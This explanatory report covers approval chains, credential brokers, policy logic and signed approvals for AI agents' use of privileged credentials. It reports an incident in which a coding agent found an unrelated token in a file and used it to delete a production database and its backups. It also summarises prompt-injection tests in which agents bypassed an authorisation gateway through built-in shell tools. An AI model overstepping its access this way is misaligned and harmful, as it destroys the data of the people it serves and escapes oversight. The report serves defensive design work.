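# Human approval, model decisions and two-person rules for AI agents' use of privileged credentials

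## What is an approval chain, and what does it protect?

An approval chain is a set of conditions that must all hold before a computer system carries out a sensitive action. Banks use approval chains for large payments, and software companies use them for changes to live systems. AI agents now do this kind of work too, and an approval chain can control when an agent uses its most powerful credentials. An AI agent is a language model with access to tools, so the text it produces can query databases, run shell commands, send emails or make purchases. The chain may require a person to approve the action, a second model to judge it, or two people to agree to it.

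### What makes a credential privileged

An agent works by calling other systems, which accept only callers that present a credential, such as a password, key or token. Most credentials allow little, but a privileged credential lets its holder do serious or irreversible things, such as change access rights or delete data in production (the live system that customers use, as opposed to a staging copy for tests). Whether a credential is privileged depends on what it actually allows, not on what its owner intended.

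In April 2026, a coding agent at PocketOS, a company that makes software for rental firms, deleted the production database using a token the company had created to add and remove web domains. Financial Express' *AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing* relays the account of the founder, Jer Crane. The agent ran into a credential mismatch during a routine task, looked for a token and found this one in an unrelated file. Crane says he did not know that the token also carried full authority over the hosting platform, including the power to delete storage volumes. One call deleted both the database and its backups, which were on the same volume. Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously* reports that the company could not fully recover its recent data, but Financial Express reports that Crane later confirmed the data had been recovered.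 The account of the agent's steps comes from Crane and from the agent's own explanation afterwards, which is weak evidence of why it acted.

An approval chain for the database password would not have prevented this. Nobody at PocketOS knew that the token needed its own approval chain, and the agent could read the token directly from a file.

### An example: the administrator password

Suppose a failed upgrade has damaged the index of the orders table in an online shop's production database, so searches return errors. An on-call engineer assigns an agent to investigate. The agent finds the fault and asks for the database's administrator password to repair the table. The requester is the agent, or the engineer who assigned it. An approver is anyone the shop's policy allows to approve or refuse the request.

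The request is reasonable, but the password gives far more access than the repair needs. Its holder can also drop the table, read every customer's address, create new accounts and switch off logging.

The shop could have settled the matter in advance with a rule that maintenance agents may use the administrator password. In *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, a survey, Zhou and Zhang (2026) distinguish grants from approvals. A grant delegates part of a user's authority to an agent under stated conditions. An approval is an explicit confirmation, by the user or a designated reviewer, that permits a sensitive operation or widens the grant. A grant alone is not enough because the agent chooses how to reach the goal, so whoever wrote the grant could not know which commands it would cover. Circumstances may also have changed by the time the agent asks. A colleague may have started to restore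 the table from a backup, or an earlier attempt that seemed to time out may have succeeded. Zhou and Zhang give the example of a task that has permission to buy one item and delegates to two purchasing agents, each with a limit of one. Two items arrive, although neither agent exceeded its limit.

*The Agent Access Model*, a reference design by Silverlock on the blog of the network company Cloudflare, sets the rule that authorisation for one action does not carry over to the next. This rule would be unworkable if a person had to approve every action. Silverlock warns that doing so produces fatigue and reflexive clicking, and he reserves human approval for decisions that warrant it. Using a privileged credential is a good candidate because it should be rare and a mistake can do a lot of damage.

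### One request from start to finish

Hartman (2026), in *Credential Broker for Agents (CB4A)*, describes a request's whole route in nine steps. The document is an individual's draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes internet standards. It expired at the end of September 2026 and has no standing as a standard, but it is unusually complete. Applied to the shop's database, and somewhat condensed, the route looks like this:

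1. The agent proposes. It signs and sends a structured request that names the agent, the database, the intended action and the time it needs.
2. A policy engine evaluates the request and works out which conditions apply. Hartman uses three tiers. Low-risk requests within the agent's usual pattern pass automatically, moderate ones go to a person by notification, and destructive or administrator-level ones go to a person who must also pass a strong identity check, for instance with a hardware security key. The shop's password belongs in the top tier.
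3. The system gathers evidence, meaning the record on which it judges each condition. For a person this can be a signed approval, and for a model a logged verdict together with its inputs.
4. The credential broker acts or refuses. The broker is the service that holds the credential and uses or releases it only when the policy is satisfied.
5. A log keeps the request, the decision, the approver's identity and the use of the credential. Silverlock wants these entries to come from the components that enforce the policy, because the same text that misleads a model into an action can also distort its account of that action.

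An approval chain should refuse a request when evidence is missing, malformed or late, which engineers call failing closed. In Hartman's middle tier, an unanswered request is denied after five minutes by default. If the log is unavailable, the broker issues no credentials.

Hartman bars the policy engine from considering the agent's stated reason for its request, because a compromised agent would write whatever would get the request approved. The design keeps the stated reason for investigators to use after an incident. In the middle tier, however, the approver's screen also displays it next to the requested action, so the agent can still influence the approver's decision.

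Step 4 can be done in three ways. The broker can log in to the database and run the repair itself, so that the agent never sees a credential. It can issue a temporary credential with narrow powers that expires within minutes. It can also hand over the real password and change it afterwards. Hartman recommends the temporary credential for general use and discourages handing over the real password, because if the change fails, the agent keeps a working password indefinitely. He says the first option gives the strongest isolation but adds delay and requires a broker that can work with every service it connects to. These drawbacks look small for one known command on one database, so letting the broker run the repair seems a good choice for the shop.

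### Why the agent neither holds the password nor does the checking

If the agent already has the password in its memory or files, an approval chain works only as long as the agent waits for approval. Relying on the model to wait is risky because anyone who can put text in front of it (in an email, a web page or a support ticket) may be able to steer it, which is called prompt injection. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) tested 15 language models on eight attack scenarios modelled on recorded incidents. Among the models that completed the tests, refusal rates ranged from 38% to 100%, and the most expensive model refused only half of the attacks.

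Kodathala then placed an authorisation gateway on a separate machine, for which the agent had no credentials, and had it check each tool call against fixed rules. After that, none of the attacks succeeded with any of the 15 models. He built the gateway and chose the scenarios himself, so this result deserves some caution. He also found that the gateway could be bypassed. When two agent runtimes (the programs that execute a model's tool calls) kept their built-in shell, file and web tools switched on, the model used those tools to carry out the sensitive action, and the gateway never checked it. A permission prompt inside the runtime is no substitute for the gateway, because an attacker who takes over the runtime's process also controls the prompt.

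The check has to run outside the agent, and the agent must not be able to bypass it. According to Hartman, this means the agent can have no network connection to the vault that holds the credentials, no permission to read secrets, and no access to the files that store them. In Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents*, Vinay Thakker, chief technology officer of KloudStax, adds that putting the vault on the same host as the agent only moves the secret. He would also require separate permissions for proposing an infrastructure change and applying it, which is how the shop's agent works.

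Thakker points out that the broker concentrates authority, and that a broker that attaches credentials to any request it receives will serve a hijacked agent as readily as a legitimate one. Hartman responds by splitting the service into a part that decides on requests without handling credentials and a part that only delivers credentials. The split keeps the long-lived password away from an intruder who captures the deciding part, but does less to stop that intruder from signing approvals that the delivering part would accept.

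### Steps, AND and OR

Each condition in a policy is a step of one of three kinds. A human approval is a yes from one entitled person. In a model decision, a model other than the acting agent decides whether the action may go ahead; Silverlock describes Google's Beyond Zero as a design that puts a reasoning engine behind each authorisation decision. An automatic check against fixed rules, like Kodathala's, is not a model decision. A quorum requires approval from at least a set number of different eligible people. The two-person rule is a quorum with that number set at two.

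AND joins steps into a chain, and every step must be completed. OR joins alternative chains, any one of which is enough. The shop's policy might require that one database administrator approves AND a reviewing model finds that the command does nothing beyond the repair, OR that two of the five administrators approve. Adding a step to a chain makes it harder for a bad request to pass, but can also hold up a good one. Another chain helps when an approver is asleep, but the shop must then secure that route to approval too.

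Many policies include another approval chain for emergencies, when the usual approvers cannot be reached. This emergency access, often called break-glass access, normally has weaker conditions. Hartman's version skips the policy engine but still requires two people. It is logged and expires after 30 minutes by default, and the organisation must review the event afterwards.

### Other things called chains

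Sources use "chain" in several senses. A delegation chain records who passed authority to whom. For example, the shop authorised the engineer, the engineer set the agent to work, and the agent may have called a second agent. Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) called the passing on of access "propagation". Access tokens can now carry the list of successive actors, and Silverlock uses that list to attribute actions to people. The list shows on whose behalf the agent is asking, but not whether anyone consented to this particular repair.

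A certificate chain of trust identifies whose key signed an approval. An administrator signs with a private key, and a certificate links that key to her name. Another certificate authenticates the issuer of the first, and so on up to a root that everyone involved has agreed to trust. The chain can be valid even if she approved the wrong thing or didn't approve anything.

In this report, an approval chain is a set of steps that must all be completed, in any order. In office software, the term often means a series of managers who sign in order. The definition here excludes Hartman's "escalation chain", which only routes an unanswered request to a manager or a backup, and the "hash chain" in his log and in Kodathala's, which makes tampering visible.

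### Where the idea comes from

The requirement that every approver in a chain agree descends from separation of privilege, one of eight principles Saltzer and Schroeder listed for protecting information in computers. A lock that needs two keys is more secure than a lock that needs one, because different people or programs can hold the keys, and then no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to open it. They credited Roger Needham with pointing out in 1973 that this applies to computers. Their examples were bank safe-deposit boxes and nuclear weapons that fire only if two people give the correct command. Their glossary calls the human approval step a "prescript", a rule that someone must follow before gaining access, which is meant to allow human judgement about whether the access is needed.

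The requirement that the two people do different jobs comes from commercial practice. David Clark and David Wilson made this separation of duty central to their 1987 account of what businesses, as opposed to armies, need from computer security. In the standard example, one clerk prepares a payment voucher and another issues the cheque. A clerk may do both jobs in the same week, but never for the same voucher. Nash and Poland examined a widely used product for financial transactions and found that it enforced a sensible separation of duty, although it met neither the US government's criteria for trusted systems nor Clark and Wilson's own rules. In the shop, the engineer who set the agent to work should therefore not count as the approver of its request.

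The nuclear version of the two-person rule is the strictest. The US Department of Energy's *Two-Person Concept (TPC)* defines the aim as ensuring that no lone individual has unrestricted access to a nuclear explosive. The US Air Force's *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013) also requires both members of the pair to hold a reliability certification, know the safety requirements of the task and be able to detect an incorrect act promptly. Two people with only interim certification may not form a team. A violation occurs when a lone person has had the opportunity to tamper, even if nobody touched anything. Emergencies allow deviations, but exercises do not count as emergencies.

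Under the nuclear rule, both people stay in the room and must step in if the other does something wrong. An administrator who approves the shop's repair from her phone sees a description of the command and usually isn't watching when it runs. Approval chains for agents also require a second person, but what that person witnesses is closer to the cheque and voucher cases.

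## How does a policy combine steps and alternative chains?

Suppose the shop lets the broker use its administrator password if the database's owner, O, approves AND the reviewing model, M, finds that the command does nothing beyond the repair, OR if any two of the three security staff, A, B and C, approve. This policy is an OR of chains, and each chain is an AND of steps, which logicians call disjunctive normal form. Any policy made of AND, OR and quorums has an equivalent in this form, however the software stores it, and writing it out this way makes it easy to see who can release the credential.

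### The evaluation procedure

The broker, or a policy engine working for it, runs a procedure like this one each time new evidence arrives:

```
decide(request, policy, evidence, now):
    if now is past request.deadline:      return REFUSE
    if a veto in the evidence applies:    return REFUSE
    for each chain in policy:
        if chain has at least one step
           and every step in it holds:    return RELEASE
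    return WAIT

holds(step):
    human approval:   valid approval from an entitled person
    model decision:   valid "allow" verdict from the named model
    quorum, k of n:   valid approvals from at least k different
                      eligible people
```

A step without valid evidence leaves its chain incomplete. Many authorisation engines immediately return yes or no, but people take time to respond, so an approval policy needs a third result for requests that are still waiting for approval. Turnkey, a company that stores wallet keys and other secrets, marks these requests as needing consensus, and no secret leaves its protected hardware until the approvals are in. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (Raghav, Pandi and colleagues, 2026) proposes an engine that returns a decision with a list of obligations, which can include getting a person's approval.

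An AND of no steps is true because it contains no step that could fail, so the procedure checks for empty chains. In Ripple's software for holding digital assets, omitting the approval workflow from a policy makes execution automatic, and the documentation advises doing this only on purpose. An OR of no chains is false, so a policy with no chains refuses everything.

A quorum is shorthand for several chains. "Two of A, B and C" means A and B, or A and C, or B and C. A quorum of k out of n people stands for n!/(k!(n−k)!) chains, which is 3 for two of three, 10 for two of five and 120 for three of ten. When a policy joins quorums with AND, their numbers of chains multiply. Rivas (2025), in *State of the Art of Private Key Security in Blockchain Ops*, gives the example of a transfer that needs two people from operations, one from finance and one from security. If those teams have five, three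 and three members, the rule stands for 10 × 3 × 3 = 90 chains, which a program can list.

### The smallest sufficient sets, and how one chain can absorb another

Four sets of approvals are just large enough to release the shop's password:

- O and M
- A and B
- A and C
- B and C

Any larger set that contains one of these also suffices. O and A together do not suffice, and neither do M and C, because neither pair completes a chain.

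Now suppose the model has agreed with O for months, and the shop adds a chain that consists of M alone, so that agents need not wait for O at night. The part of the policy that involves O and M is now M or (O and M). By the absorption law of logic,

M ∨ (O ∧ M) = M.

Both sides are true if M allows the action and false if M refuses, so O's answer makes no difference. The smallest sufficient sets are now M alone and the three pairs of security staff. O may still receive a notification for every request, and the log may still show O's approval next to the model's verdict, but the broker would have released the password without O's approval.

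A program can check for redundant chains before anyone saves a policy. It first writes out the quorums as separate chains, then tests whether all the steps of one chain also appear in another. If they do, the longer chain is redundant. For example, a chain with A alone makes "A and B" and "A and C" redundant, but not "B and C". The test assumes that M is the same decision in both chains. If the chain with M alone uses a stricter review than the owner chain does, O still matters for requests that pass only the looser review. If it uses a looser review, the owner chain is fully redundant, because every request that passes the strict review also passes the loose one.

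Absorption can also be deliberate. Turnkey suggests that a company start by having a person approve each secret an agent asks for. When the same request keeps coming back, the person adds a policy that lets the agent fetch that class of secret alone, and the prompts stop. The old requirement, agent and human, is then redundant for the whole class, so a lot depends on how narrowly the person defines the class. The shop could limit its new chain in the same way. If R means "the command only reads data", then

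(R ∧ M) ∨ (O ∧ M) = M ∧ (R ∨ O),

and every command that changes something by this route still needs O.

Anyone who can edit the policy alone can add a chain alone, so Rivas considers it critical that policy changes require approval under the policy already in force. Dfns, another wallet company, tries to prevent customers from creating a policy they can never change. It does not let them block policy changes outright, and it requires more eligible approvers than the quorum unless the person who proposes a change may also approve it.

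### What AND and OR leave open

If a policy uses only AND and OR, a refusal has the same effect as no answer. If the owner, O, rejects the repair because it would lock the orders table at the busiest hour, the owner chain fails, but A and B can still release the password through the security quorum. The shop may want this, so that one person cannot block the repair. If O should be able to stop it, the shop has to add a veto and decide what the veto cancels. For instance, C's refusal could void only the security quorum or end the whole request.

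In ServiceNow's workflow software, a setting determines whether one rejection ends the request at once or leaves it open for other responses. If the designer has chosen to wait for "anyone to approve", one approval is enough even when other people have rejected the request. Administrators do not always expect a request to stay open after a rejection. In *SCSM Review Activity = Rejected*, a post on a Microsoft forum, cpierce1720 described a review with two reviewers and a 50% threshold. When one reviewer rejected the request, it stayed open because the other's approval would still have met the threshold. The review failed as intended only after the administrator gave both reviewers a veto.

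A veto also makes timing matter, because new evidence can then count against a request instead of only helping it. The broker acts as soon as a chain is complete, so O's refusal blocks the request only if it arrives before the approval that completes the security quorum. O's veto has little effect unless the broker waits for a set period before acting.

A step that times out without an answer should count as incomplete. One Identity's *Activities configured in an approval workflow are not processed* describes a product whose workflow continues only after an approval, so an unanswered request gets no further than a rejected one. Under a rule that let requests proceed unless someone objected within an hour, a missed notification would count as consent. A timeout on one step need not end the whole request. If O does not answer, the security staff should still be able to approve the request until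 its own deadline.

Approvals can also expire. HashiCorp's *Use control groups for authorization*, from the manual for its credential store, Vault, includes a rule that counts a manager's approval only if it was given in the last hour. If the shop applied that rule to its security staff, and A approved at 9:00 and B at 10:30, A would have to approve again. The example in *Control groups* from OpenBao, an open-source relative of Vault, keeps an authorisation valid for up to five days. That seems too long for a database repair, because the table could change many times before the repair is made.

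Suppose O has approved but M has not answered, and A has approved but no other security member has. Two people have said yes, but each has completed half of a different chain. The procedure above does not combine the halves, but a rule that pools all approvals into a single total would. Turnkey's *Access control* warns that a filter matching either of two tags (labels on user accounts) counts approvers from both in any combination. If the shop asked for "two people tagged owner or security", O and A would suffice, and the model's verdict would no longer matter. If O and A are an acceptable pair, the shop should add them as a separate chain.

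**One person in two roles.** If O also belongs to the security staff, one approval from O can count in both chains. This doesn't shorten either chain, because the broker needs only one complete chain. Within a single chain, however, double counting does reduce the number of people needed. Turnkey gives a rule that requires one approver from security and two from operations, and notes that someone with both tags counts towards both minimums, so two people can satisfy a rule that appears to need three. HashiCorp documents the same behaviour for someone who belongs to both the managers and superusers groups. Adding a third condition to Turnkey's rule, that at least three different people with either tag approve, fixes this. Any group that meets all three conditions can fill the one security place and the two operations places with three different people.

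AND and OR give the same result in any order, and in Turnkey's system the first submission opens the request and each identical one after it counts as an approval. Some organisations want later approvers to act only after an earlier review, and Ripple's *Policy examples* includes ordered steps for these cases. Ordering doesn't change the smallest sufficient sets, but the procedure must also reject an approval that comes too early. Ordering can also save work. For example, svault-ai, a small open-source secret store, evaluates its fixed policy first and then consults a model only for sensitive secrets.

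### Conflicting verdicts in XACML and Cedar

In a larger organisation, different teams write different rules, so one rule may permit a request that another denies. Policy languages need a way to resolve these conflicts. In the long-standing standard, OASIS's *eXtensible Access Control Markup Language (XACML) Version 3.0* (2013), a rule or policy returns Permit, Deny, NotApplicable or Indeterminate (an error), and the policy author chooses an algorithm to combine the results. *Combining algorithms*, by the authorisation software vendor Axiomatics, lists nine. The International Telecommunication Union's more recent version of the standard, *eXtensible Access Control Markup Language (XACML) 3.1* (2024), also defines several.

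Under deny-overrides, as Axiomatics describes it, any Deny makes the result Deny. If there is no Deny, any Indeterminate makes the result Indeterminate, and a Permit counts only when there is neither. Permit-overrides gives Permit priority over Deny. In pseudocode that OASIS members circulated in 2002, the function returns Permit as soon as one rule does. Deny-unless-permit also gives Permit priority, but HL7's *Data Access Policies*, a guide from the health-data standards body, explains that this algorithm must never return Indeterminate or NotApplicable. Under first-applicable, the first rule to return Permit or Deny determines the result, so reordering the rules can change the outcome.

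Cedar, an open-source policy language from Amazon, always combines policies the same way. It denies a request if any forbid policy matches. Otherwise, it allows the request if at least one permit policy matches and denies it if none does. Cedar skips any policy that produces an error.

| Results of the rules | Deny-overrides | Permit-overrides | Deny-unless-permit | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One permits, another denies | Deny | Permit | Permit | Deny |
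| One permits, a denying rule has an error | Indeterminate | Permit | Permit | Allow |
| A permitting rule has an error, nothing else applies | Indeterminate | Indeterminate | Deny | Deny |
| No rule applies | NotApplicable | NotApplicable | Deny | Deny |

The broker should treat every answer except Permit or Allow as a refusal. This doesn't prevent the failure in the second row, where Cedar skips a broken forbid policy and allows the request it was meant to stop. Skipping a broken permit policy fails closed. Cedar's designers considered denying every request when any policy has an error, but rejected this because an application that worked well with 100 policies could start refusing everything when someone added a faulty 101st.

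That argument is persuasive for a photo-sharing site but weaker for the shop's administrator password, where a wrongful release could do more harm than a refused repair. Cedar reports errors alongside its decision, so the shop's broker can refuse any request that produces an error in a forbid policy. The shop could also replace the policy that forbids repairs during a change freeze with a condition in each permit policy that no freeze is in force. An error in checking that condition would then block the request. However, someone would have to remember to add the condition to every new chain, whereas one forbid policy covers them all.

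To write the shop's policy in Cedar, which Amazon also uses in its platform for AI agents, an engineer would use one permit policy per chain. Cedar evaluates the facts that come with a request but does not collect approvals, so the broker would gather them and include them in the request. A forbid policy gives O a veto over every chain, while an "unless" clause in one permit policy limits the veto to that chain. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* stresses that Cedar evaluates each policy independently. An author can therefore add a permit policy without reading the existing ones, which is convenient, but the new policy can easily make a colleague's stricter chain redundant by accident.

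### Turnkey's consensus expressions

In Turnkey's *Policy language*, `approvers` stands for the list of users who have approved a request. Authors can test the list for a particular person, filter it by tag, count it, and join the tests with `&&` (AND) and `||` (OR). If the reviewing model has its own user account, the shop's policy fits in one expression:

```
(approvers.any(u, u.id == 'OWNER')
   && approvers.any(u, u.id == 'MODEL'))
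|| (approvers.filter(u, u.tags.contains('SECURITY')).count() >= 2)
```

The parentheses matter because Turnkey gives `&&` and `||` equal rank and groups them from left to right, whereas many languages group `&&` first. If someone put the security quorum, S, first and wrote `S || O && M`, the engine would evaluate it as `(S || O) && M`, and two security staff could no longer approve without the model. In a policy that allows access, this mistake makes the rule too strict, and someone will probably complain. People are less likely to notice it in a policy that denies access, where it makes the denial too narrow.

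Turnkey's engine also evaluates both sides of an OR even when the left side already determines the result, and an error on either side disables the whole policy. A condition that refers to a wallet OR a private key therefore always fails, because a signing request contains only one of the two. Turnkey advises writing a separate policy for each kind of action. As in Cedar, a DENY policy that hits an error does not deny anything.

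Separate policies work as alternatives because one matching ALLOW policy is enough. Turnkey first checks whether enough of the organisation's root users (its top-level administrators) have approved the request. If they have, the request goes through regardless of any policy. Otherwise, any matching DENY policy blocks it. If no DENY policy matches, any matching ALLOW policy permits it, and if there is none, Turnkey refuses the request. The root quorum is therefore an extra chain that does not appear in any policy, and the shop would have to add it to its list of smallest sufficient sets.

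When an agent requests several secrets at once, Turnkey combines their policy checks with AND, so the agent receives none of the secrets unless every check returns an allow.

### Vault's control groups and its rule for agents

When a request needs approval under HashiCorp Vault's control groups, Vault gives the requester a temporary token instead of the secret. The requester sends the approvers a reference to that token and, once they have all authorised the request, exchanges the token for the result. A policy can set several conditions, called factors, and Vault requires all of them. Each factor names one or more groups and the number of approvals needed, which can come from any of those groups. A policy can therefore require two approvals from managers or leads and one from a superuser. The control-group block has no notation for alternative chains.

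The shop can still get its policy into this form by multiplying it out:

(O ∨ A ∨ B) ∧ (O ∨ A ∨ C) ∧ (O ∨ B ∨ C) ∧ (M ∨ A ∨ B) ∧ (M ∨ A ∨ C) ∧ (M ∨ B ∨ C)

Each bracket becomes a factor that needs one approval, with a one-member group for each person and for the model. O and M together satisfy all six factors, as does any pair of security staff. O and A fail on "M or B or C". The translation works only because Vault lets one person's authorisation count for several factors, the same rule that allowed two people to fill three places. The translated policy is hard to read, and a reviewer could easily miss a wrong name in a bracket. Sentinel, the policy language Vault also accepts, seems the better choice here. HashiCorp's Sentinel example loops over the authorisations and counts them, and a few more lines could express the OR directly.

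Adding a rule can have opposite effects in Turnkey and Vault. A new ALLOW policy in Turnkey opens another route to the secret. In one of HashiCorp's examples for Vault, two policy entries cover the same path and their requirements add up, so deleting a secret there needs two superusers and also an administrator. An engineer who moves from Vault to Turnkey and adds a policy to tighten access may loosen it instead.

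For AI agents that act on a person's behalf, Vault has a separate rule that uses only AND. When HashiCorp announced it for early-access customers, an action had to fall within four sets of permissions: those of the person, those of the agent, a ceiling on what the agent may ever do for someone else, and the details of the particular request. The setup guide, HashiCorp's *Secure agent permissions with Vault*, drops the agent's own permissions in these cases, which leaves

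allowed = person ∩ ceiling ∩ request.

In the guide's demonstration, an agent creates a secret and then tries to overwrite it. The person's policy and the ceiling both allow updates, but the token for the request does not, so Vault rejects the overwrite. With a new token that includes updates, the same command succeeds. Each of the three may permit many actions, but the agent can take only those that all three permit.

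*Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) also uses AND to add its rules for agents to an organisation's existing policy. It builds on OpenFGA, an open-source authorisation system whose language includes "or", "and" and "but not", so the underlying policy can still contain alternatives and exclusions. The shop could require that the action is within the agent's delegated permissions AND that one of the approval chains is complete. It would then have to decide whose permissions to delegate. If the on-call engineer has no right to repair tables as an administrator, the agent working for him has none either, and the password will not be released even if an approval chain is complete.

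## What shows that a person approved this exact action?

When the broker receives notice that the database's owner, O, has approved the repair of the orders table, it needs evidence that the approval came from O and covers the command about to run. A company can collect this evidence in several ways, from a click in a window to a cryptographic signature. A useful way to compare these methods is by who else could have produced the same record.

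### From a click to a signature

The weakest evidence is a click in the agent's own window. Many coding agents pause before a risky command and show a button that allows it. The record shows little more than that the program running the agent received a click. A colleague at the same keyboard, or an agent that controls the mouse or the browser, could have clicked the button. An intruder who has taken over the program can write the record without a click. These prompts still catch honest mistakes, so they are useful for low-risk commands.

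A reply in the team's chat is somewhat better evidence. The chat service can confirm that O's account posted "yes, go ahead" at 14:03. The broker has to fetch the reply directly from the chat service, because otherwise it has only the agent's word that O agreed. It may also be unclear what "yes" refers to, since the agent may have posted two proposals or edited one after O answered. Quoting a request number shows which request O meant, but not what the request contained when O replied. Anyone who gets into O's chat account can also reply as O.

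O could instead sign in to an approval page that the broker runs, read the request there and click a button. The agent has no access to that session unless it works in O's browser or can read the browser's files. The click shows that O's account approved request 4711. However, Schrock (2026) points out in *Authorization Receipts for High-Risk Agent Actions* that a click in a workflow tool is usually recorded in a database that the tool's operator can change. An auditor then has to trust the operator about who clicked and what request 4711 contained. The shop can make O sign in again for each sensitive request, which helps protect against misuse of stolen or unattended sessions, but a fresh login on its own leaves no lasting proof of what O approved.

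The strongest of the four is a signature from a device that the agent cannot operate. O's phone holds a private key and uses it to sign a description of the action after O gives a fingerprint or PIN. The broker has only the matching public key, so it can check O's signature but cannot forge one. An auditor can make the same check years later without relying on the broker's database. The signature shows that a key registered to O signed this description, but not what was on O's screen, whether O understood it, or whether someone was pressuring O.

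Some "signed" approvals are weaker than this. Schrock distinguishes keys in an approver's hardware, software keys on the approver's computer, and keys that the operator of the approval system holds and uses on the approver's behalf. He advises treating a signature made with the last kind of key as the operator's own claim, which makes it no better than the click on the approval page. Whoever keeps the list of approvers' keys could also register their own key under O's name. To guard against this, Schrock proposes that the company sign the list with a key the operator does not hold, or that an administrator or several existing approvers countersign each new entry.

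A signature from O's phone seems worth the trouble for the administrator password, because the shop should rarely need that password and O only has to pick up a phone to sign.

### A signed approval, step by step

The phone can make this signature with a passkey, a key pair that many websites accept in place of a password. W3C's *Web Authentication* (2026), or WebAuthn, is the web standard for passkeys. At login, a website sends random bytes, called a challenge, and the authenticator (such as a phone or a USB security key) signs them with the private key. A signed approval works the same way, except that the challenge is a hash that depends on the action.

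Suppose the shop's database runs on PostgreSQL, and the agent proposes to rebuild the indexes of the orders table while customers keep ordering. In Schrock's design, slightly simplified, the approval works like this:

1. **Write the action in canonical form.** The broker puts every detail that matters into a record with a fixed layout. It sorts the field names and leaves no spaces between fields, so that any two programs produce the same bytes:

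```
{"command":"REINDEX TABLE CONCURRENTLY orders","database":"shop-production","requester":"maintenance-agent-7"}
```

2. **Hash it.** The SHA-256 function turns these bytes into a 256-bit number, H. Nobody knows a practical way to find two different records with the same hash.
3. **Add the circumstances.** A second record contains H, O's identifier, the version of the policy, the service that will check the approval, a random number used only once (a nonce), and the times of issue and expiry, here 14:00 and 14:15. The broker hashes this record too and gets c.
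4. **Show it to the approver.** O's phone receives the action itself, recomputes H, and rejects the request if the result differs. It then builds the description on the screen from the same bytes that it hashed.
5. **Sign.** O reads the description and gives a fingerprint, and the authenticator signs c as its challenge.
6. **Check the approval.** The broker checks that the signature matches O's registered key, that O may approve this action and did not request it, that the policy is still the same, that the time is before 14:15, and that nobody has used the approval yet.
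7. **Compare and run.** The broker hashes the action it is about to carry out and compares the result with H. If they match, it marks the approval as used and sends the command.

In symbols:

H = SHA-256(action)

c = SHA-256(H, approver, policy, service, nonce, issue time, expiry)

The signature covers c, which depends on H, which depends on every byte of the action. This link is called action binding. If several people must approve, Schrock gives each of them a separate second record with its own nonce. If the shop needs the same repair again next month, the short action record above would give the same H, but the new nonce would give a new c, and the old signature would not match it. Schrock's full action record also includes the time of the request, so H would change too.

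In step 5, the broker must require what W3C calls user verification, which means a PIN, a password or a biometric check. A test of user presence requires only a touch, which anyone holding the security key can provide. Even user verification does not identify a person, because, as W3C notes, several people can register fingerprints on one device or know the same PIN. If O's deputy has registered a fingerprint on O's phone, the deputy's approval looks the same as O's.

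### When one parameter changes

O signs at 14:04 and the broker sends the command, but it fails. The broker's database library wraps commands in a transaction, and PostgreSQL refuses to rebuild indexes concurrently inside one. The agent responds by dropping a single word:

```
REINDEX TABLE orders
```

The second command will run and repair the same table, but it blocks changes to the table until it finishes, so customers can't place orders. The broker writes the command in canonical form and gets a hash, H′, that differs from H. O's signature therefore does not cover the command, and the broker refuses it. The agent has to submit a new request, and O can decide whether the shop can do without new orders during the repair. If the approval page had recorded only "O approved the index repair", that description would have fitted both commands.

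The comparison also fails when a change is harmless. An extra space inside the command changes the hash, because canonical form standardises the record's layout but not the text of the command. The agent should therefore settle the details before anyone reviews them. Otherwise, O will have to approve trivial corrections and may start approving them without reading them.

Canonical form has weak points. If a record contains the field "database" twice, one program may read the first value and another the second, so the phone could display one database while the broker connects to the other. Schrock requires every program to reject records with duplicate fields, malformed characters, very large numbers or very deep nesting. HARP Protocol's *HARP-CORE Specification*, another design for signed approvals of agents' actions, discourages decimal fractions because different platforms may write the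 same number differently. If the program that enforces approvals cannot reproduce the exact bytes, it must refuse the action.

Binding also covers only what the record contains. If the command were "run repair.sh", the hash would cover the script's name but not its contents, and someone could edit the script after O approved it, so the record should also include a hash of the contents. Schrock lets a record carry a salted hash in place of a sensitive value, such as an account number, if the system that executes the action can recompute the hash.

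### Expiry and single use

Schrock's example allows 15 minutes between issue and expiry, compared with up to five days in OpenBao's. With a short period, some requests will expire before the approver sees them, but that seems acceptable for a production database. HARP Protocol recommends allowing for clocks that differ by up to 60 seconds.

To enforce single use, the broker has to keep a record of each approval it has accepted. If it deleted a record before the approval expired, the same approval would work again, so HARP Protocol requires the enforcing program to keep each record at least until the approval expires, plus the allowance for clocks. HARP also defines looser approvals. A "timebox" approval is valid for one exact action until a set time, and policy may allow repeated use within that time. A "session" approval applies to a working session, and the enforcing program must reject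 any that does not identify its session. Neither suits the administrator password, because O would no longer judge each use.

If a shop runs two copies of its broker for reliability, both need to share one list of used approvals. Otherwise, each copy could accept the same approval once. Schrock guarantees single use only for services that share one record and update it in a single indivisible step, and he says a receipt alone cannot show that no other system has used the same approval. Naming the service in the signed record at least prevents an approval meant for the shop's broker from working at an unrelated one.

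Single-use approvals make failures harder to handle. If the connection drops just after the broker sends the command, the broker has no record of whether the repair ran, and the approval is already used. The broker marks the approval as used before sending the command because, if it did so afterwards, a crash in between would leave the approval valid. Someone should check the table before the agent asks O for another approval.

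### Reaching the approver through CIBA

O may be at lunch when the agent asks, so the request has to reach O's own device. This is called out-of-band approval because the request travels by a different route from the agent's conversation. A common way to build it is Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA), a specification from the OpenID Foundation. In the shop, the broker would contact the company's identity provider, the service that handles staff logins, and name O. The provider would then send a prompt to O's phone and give the broker a reference number for the request. O accepts or refuses on the phone. The broker asks the provider for the result at intervals, or waits for a notification, and receives a token if O accepted.

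The agent takes no part in this exchange, so a misled agent cannot answer for O. However, CIBA alone gives O little information about the request. The broker can include a short "binding message", such as a code that appears on both O's phone and the engineer's screen. The code lets O match the prompt to the request, but it does not describe the repair.

Rich Authorization Requests (RAR), an extension from 2023 of OAuth, the common standard for giving applications limited access, can supply the description. OAuth permissions are traditionally short labels such as "database.write". RAR replaces the label with a structured description, and a CIBA request can carry one:

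```
"authorization_details": [{
  "type": "database_maintenance",
  "actions": ["reindex"],
  "locations": ["https://db.shop.example/production"],
  "identifier": "orders",
  "concurrently": true
}]
```

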